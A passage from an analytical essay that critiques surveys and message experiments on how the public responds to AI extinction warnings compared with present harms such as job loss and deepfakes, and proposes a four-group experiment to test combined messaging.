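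The extinction result rests on only three one-sentence messages, and different ones might have scored better or worse. A single message can change such a small average a lot, as happened with the mental health theme. One of its messages was a personal story about AI as "a good therapist" that made the speaker doubt what was real. Respondents disliked it so much that it lowered the average for the whole theme, which was about zero without it.

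Trippenbach and colleagues kept the messages similar in length and tried several approaches to each theme, such as stressing the risk or appealing to consensus. The theme mattered more than the approach. But the researchers favor campaigning on everyday harms, so they weren't the ideal people to write the extinction messages. The comparison would have been fairer if ControlAI had written them.

The ranking also only compares the messages with each other, so it doesn't show how much any of them changes what people do. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 4% of people would sign a petition after reading nothing, 11% after reading about extinction and 12% after reading about jobs. Extinction would rank last even though it nearly tripled the signatures. MaxDiff can't measure this effect because it has no group that reads nothing. It also relies on people's predictions of what would move them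 to sign a petition or contact a representative, and those predictions aren't always accurate.

None of the 18 messages combined extinction with a present harm, and deepfakes weren't among the themes. Each screen showed four messages drawn at random, so an extinction message would have appeared with at least one about jobs or children about three-quarters of the time. But respondents had to choose between these messages, which is nearly the opposite of seeing how one supports another. The test is therefore decent evidence that Americans find extinction a weaker reason to act than threats to their jobs, but it doesn't test whether talking about jobs would make them believe in extinction.

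### Environment 100, extinction 14

Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, described a "mobilization gap" in AI safety in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding request posted on the crowdfunding site Manifund. It said that majorities tell pollsters they're concerned, but almost nobody joins anything. It planned to have different people read about different harms, then compare their willingness to act and whether they took a real step, such as signing a petition.

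The randomized, preregistered trial that followed, dated March 2026, covered 3,467 British adults and eleven harms. On the Lab's index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of the eleven. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a petition for AI regulation.

The score of exactly 100 looks like it comes from setting the top harm to 100 and scaling the others against it. It can't mean that everyone was ready to act over data centers' water use, and extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act over it. This kind of scaling can also make a small gap look large. If the signature rates for all the harms had fallen between 24% and 28%, the index could still run from a low number to 100.

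The sample is also small for comparing eleven harms. If the Lab divided people evenly among them, as the plan implies, each group had about 315 members. When about a quarter of people sign, two groups of that size must differ by roughly seven percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The trial can distinguish a very strong message from a very weak one, but it probably can't rank the messages in between.

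Still, it is an independent test in another country with a different method, and extinction came last again. The two tests' results agree on little else. Jobs won easily in the United States but did only moderately well in Britain. The environment won there, but Trippenbach and colleagues didn't include an environmental theme. News coverage may explain some of the difference. Participants' written answers showed more anger about child safety during the week when the Grok scandal was at its height, so the order of harms in a single trial may partly reflect that month's news.

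Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. If that pattern is causal, campaigners have a good reason to mention deepfakes and chatbots, because people can be angry at whoever is responsible for them. But the Lab's index measures willingness to act, so a high score for a combined message, if anyone tested one, could still reflect grievance.

The funding proposal lists the risk that messages that work in controlled settings may fail outside them, and it includes a plan to check the experiments against interviews and historical cases. This risk applies to both extinction's poor score and the environment's good one, since a person who ignores a warning on a screen might act after a friend invites them to something.

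### An hour with Nate Soares

The Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares is the only one of these studies in which people heard the extinction argument at length. On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to hear Soares talk about his book. He spoke for 13 minutes, then talked with Kestin for about 35 minutes. Kestin raised counterarguments, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

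Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI will cause extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power for humanity. They had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. This assumption rules out government intervention, so it should push estimates up. The median estimate among the 89 people who answered both times rose from 50% to 70%.

The large rise in the median is partly a product of how the survey recorded answers. People picked from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60% or 60 to 80%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each. When the middle person's answer moves up by one range, the median rises 20 points, even if hardly anyone else's answer has changed. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 respondents, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

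The rise was largest among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, averaging 12 percentage points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none went up and two went down. Ten people are far too few to support a conclusion, and the experts may simply have heard all the arguments already.

Without a comparison group, we can't say how much of the change came from the argument. People who have just listened to an author for an hour may give the answer they think he would like, even anonymously. Some of the 40 people who filled in only the first survey may have left early because they were unimpressed. A talk on another subject the same evening, with the same questions before and after, would have helped separate these effects.

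Still, the event has some value as a counterexample. The extinction claim seems able to gain believers without being paired with present harms such as deepfakes, at least when somebody explains it properly to a bookish audience that chose to come. A petition can't offer an hour of explanation, so the practical choice may be between a short warning about extinction alone and a short one that also mentions present harms. The Harvard survey is no help in choosing between them.

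### Survival is central, but AI extinction isn't

Among the six conditions for resonance, centrality (how much a frame's concerns matter in people's lives) is the one that priority polls come closest to measuring. Taken together, the results of these polls and the message tests seem puzzling.

Extinction came last in both message tests, behind jobs, even though it threatens what people value most, their own lives and their children's. The centrality of a message therefore depends on whether people think the value it appeals to is really at stake, as well as on how important that value is to them.

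A person who gives AI extinction a 1% chance and losing their job a 40% chance may sensibly spend the weekend retraining. Hoes and Gilardi's respondents, who thought existential risks much less likely than immediate harms, may have been in roughly this position. If people rank extinction low because they doubt the claim, persuading them would raise its rank, but if they rank it low because it seems distant, even those who believe the claim will keep putting it below everyday concerns such as rent. Pollsters could separate the two explanations by asking each person for both a probability and a ranking, then checking whether those who give extinction a 20% chance rank it much higher than those who give it 1%.

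Most polls measure only one of belief, concern and action. Kestin and Soares cite a YouGov poll of July 2023 in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Respondents could agree without ranking any other issue lower.

The result is very different when people have to rank AI against other problems. In the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, as Trippenbach and colleagues report. Yet 57% of the same public were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. People can be worried about AI when a pollster brings it up without thinking about it afterward.

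Support for the extinction claim also depends on who is asked. In 2024, a student association put the same "global priority" sentence to 273 Harvard undergraduates, and about 40% agreed. At Soares's event on the same campus, 93% agreed before he spoke. Support measured at a meeting, in a petition or through a campaign's mailing list reflects only the views of people who chose to take part.

Some signs suggest that AI's low rank may not last. *UK Compass*, a British report that draws on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults, reports that strong views on AI are increasingly shaping how people vote. It opens with a former teacher in Lancashire who says of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." That remark resembles the larger grievance about "the system" that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, and it has no obvious connection with extinction. People may also overstate how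 much AI affects their vote when the whole survey is about AI.

In King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, a June 2026 survey of 2,055 British adults, 42% said they deliberately limit how much AI they use, largely over privacy and security. Limiting use is a form of action and takes more effort than agreeing with a survey statement, but it would do nothing to stop a superintelligence. The majority for slowing AI down in September's Reuters/Ipsos poll is similarly hard to interpret, because someone can want a slowdown over electric bills without ever thinking about extinction.

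Making AI a more salient issue might also have a drawback. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, which recorded whether they signed petitions on Change.org. Participants knew little about AI, were pessimistic about its effects on work, and wanted governments to intervene, but they weren't politically divided over it. The paper's subtitle states its conclusion, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential." The experiment was mainly about jobs and the economy. If the result holds for other harms, a campaigner who makes an extinction warning seem partisan by adding a complaint about billionaires or data centers could get fewer signatures on both subjects.

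### Whether concern about losing control has fallen

Two very different trends are linked to the Seismic Foundation. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, write that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60% in various polls, citing Seismic's own report among them. Campaigners also circulate a claim that Seismic found a fall from 67% to 36% in two years.

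Sampling error can't explain the 24-point gap between 60% and 36%. With about 10,000 respondents, chance would account for a difference of a point or so. The two figures must come from different questions, different countries or different ways of counting who is "concerned." A pollster who counts everyone "somewhat" or "very" worried will get a much bigger number than one who counts only the "very" worried.

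Showing the steep fall also requires two measurements, and Seismic carried out its five-country fieldwork only in June 2025. The starting figure of 67% would have to come from an earlier poll, and unless that poll put the same question to a similar sample, the fall could be due entirely to a change of wording. The steady 60% summarizes several polls and has the same weakness to a lesser degree. So neither figure should be used as a trend. It would be particularly rash to cite a halving of concern as evidence that extinction warnings have backfired, or steady concern as evidence that they have worked.

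Even if people are concerned about catastrophic AI risks, they may not believe those risks are likely. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite polls in which both experts and the public consider them unlikely.

### The experiment that is still missing

None of these studies has all four groups needed to test the combined message. Researchers would need to randomly assign people to read a claim about a present harm, the extinction warning, both, or neither, and then ask them to estimate the chance that AI will kill nearly everyone.

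The table has invented averages for three possible results.

| Result | Neither | Present harm only | Extinction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry-over | 10% | 13% | 15% | 18% |
| No effect | 10% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Discounting | 10% | 10% | 15% | 12% |

In each row, the extinction warning by itself raises belief by 5 percentage points. Two subtractions then measure what the present harm does:

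effect of the harm by itself = present harm only − neither

effect of adding the harm to the warning = both − extinction only

Both are 3 points with carry-over and zero with no effect. With discounting, the harm has no effect by itself but reduces the warning's effect by 3 points, which would fit the grievance reading. If people heard the warning only as a complaint and ignored the extinction part, the last figure would be 10%, the same as for people who had read nothing.

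A campaign that compared its combined message only with no message would miss this. Belief is higher in the "both" group than in the "neither" group in every row, by 8, 5 and 2 points, so the campaign would report a success each time, even where the deepfake paragraph had cancelled more than half the effect of the extinction paragraph.

The two subtractions can give different results. Suppose the averages were 10% with neither message, 10% with the present harm alone, 15% with the extinction warning alone and 18% with both. The present harm would then do nothing by itself but would make the warning more convincing, perhaps because people had read about the company's carelessness before reading about its dangerous machine. If the averages were instead 10%, 13%, 15% and 15%, the harm would raise belief by itself, so carry-over would be real, but the combined message would be no more convincing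 than the warning alone.

The extinction passage has to be identical in both groups that read it. Otherwise the combined message might do badly only because the extinction argument was shortened to make room for present harms. The other groups should read neutral text of matching length, such as a passage on how people use AI to plan holidays, so that no group is more tired than another. A second version of the experiment could hold the total length constant and let the extinction passage shrink, to match the situation of a campaigner with a fixed amount of space on a leaflet.

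The evidence discussed earlier suggests that reading about the break-in at Hugging Face should raise belief in the extinction claim more than reading about sexual deepfakes does. If deepfakes raise it just as much, people are probably responding out of a general dislike of AI. Researchers could also test whether people need help to see the connection, by giving some readers one extra sentence explaining what the harm and the extinction claim have in common.

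Given the British trial, the combined message could plausibly attract more signatures but less belief, so the researchers should measure both. Asking again a month later would show whether any effect lasted. They would also need to name in advance any groups they expect to react differently, such as people who use chatbots every day.

The experiment would need about 4,400 people, or 1,100 in each of four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two groups, assuming people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Detecting a 3-point gap between the two between-group differences would take twice as many, about 8,700. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800. Manifund lists Social Change Lab's budget for recruiting about 1,600 participants as $13,175, but it isn't clear whether that was 1,600 in each country or in Britain and America combined. At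 those prices, recruiting 4,400 people would cost roughly $18,000 to $36,000.
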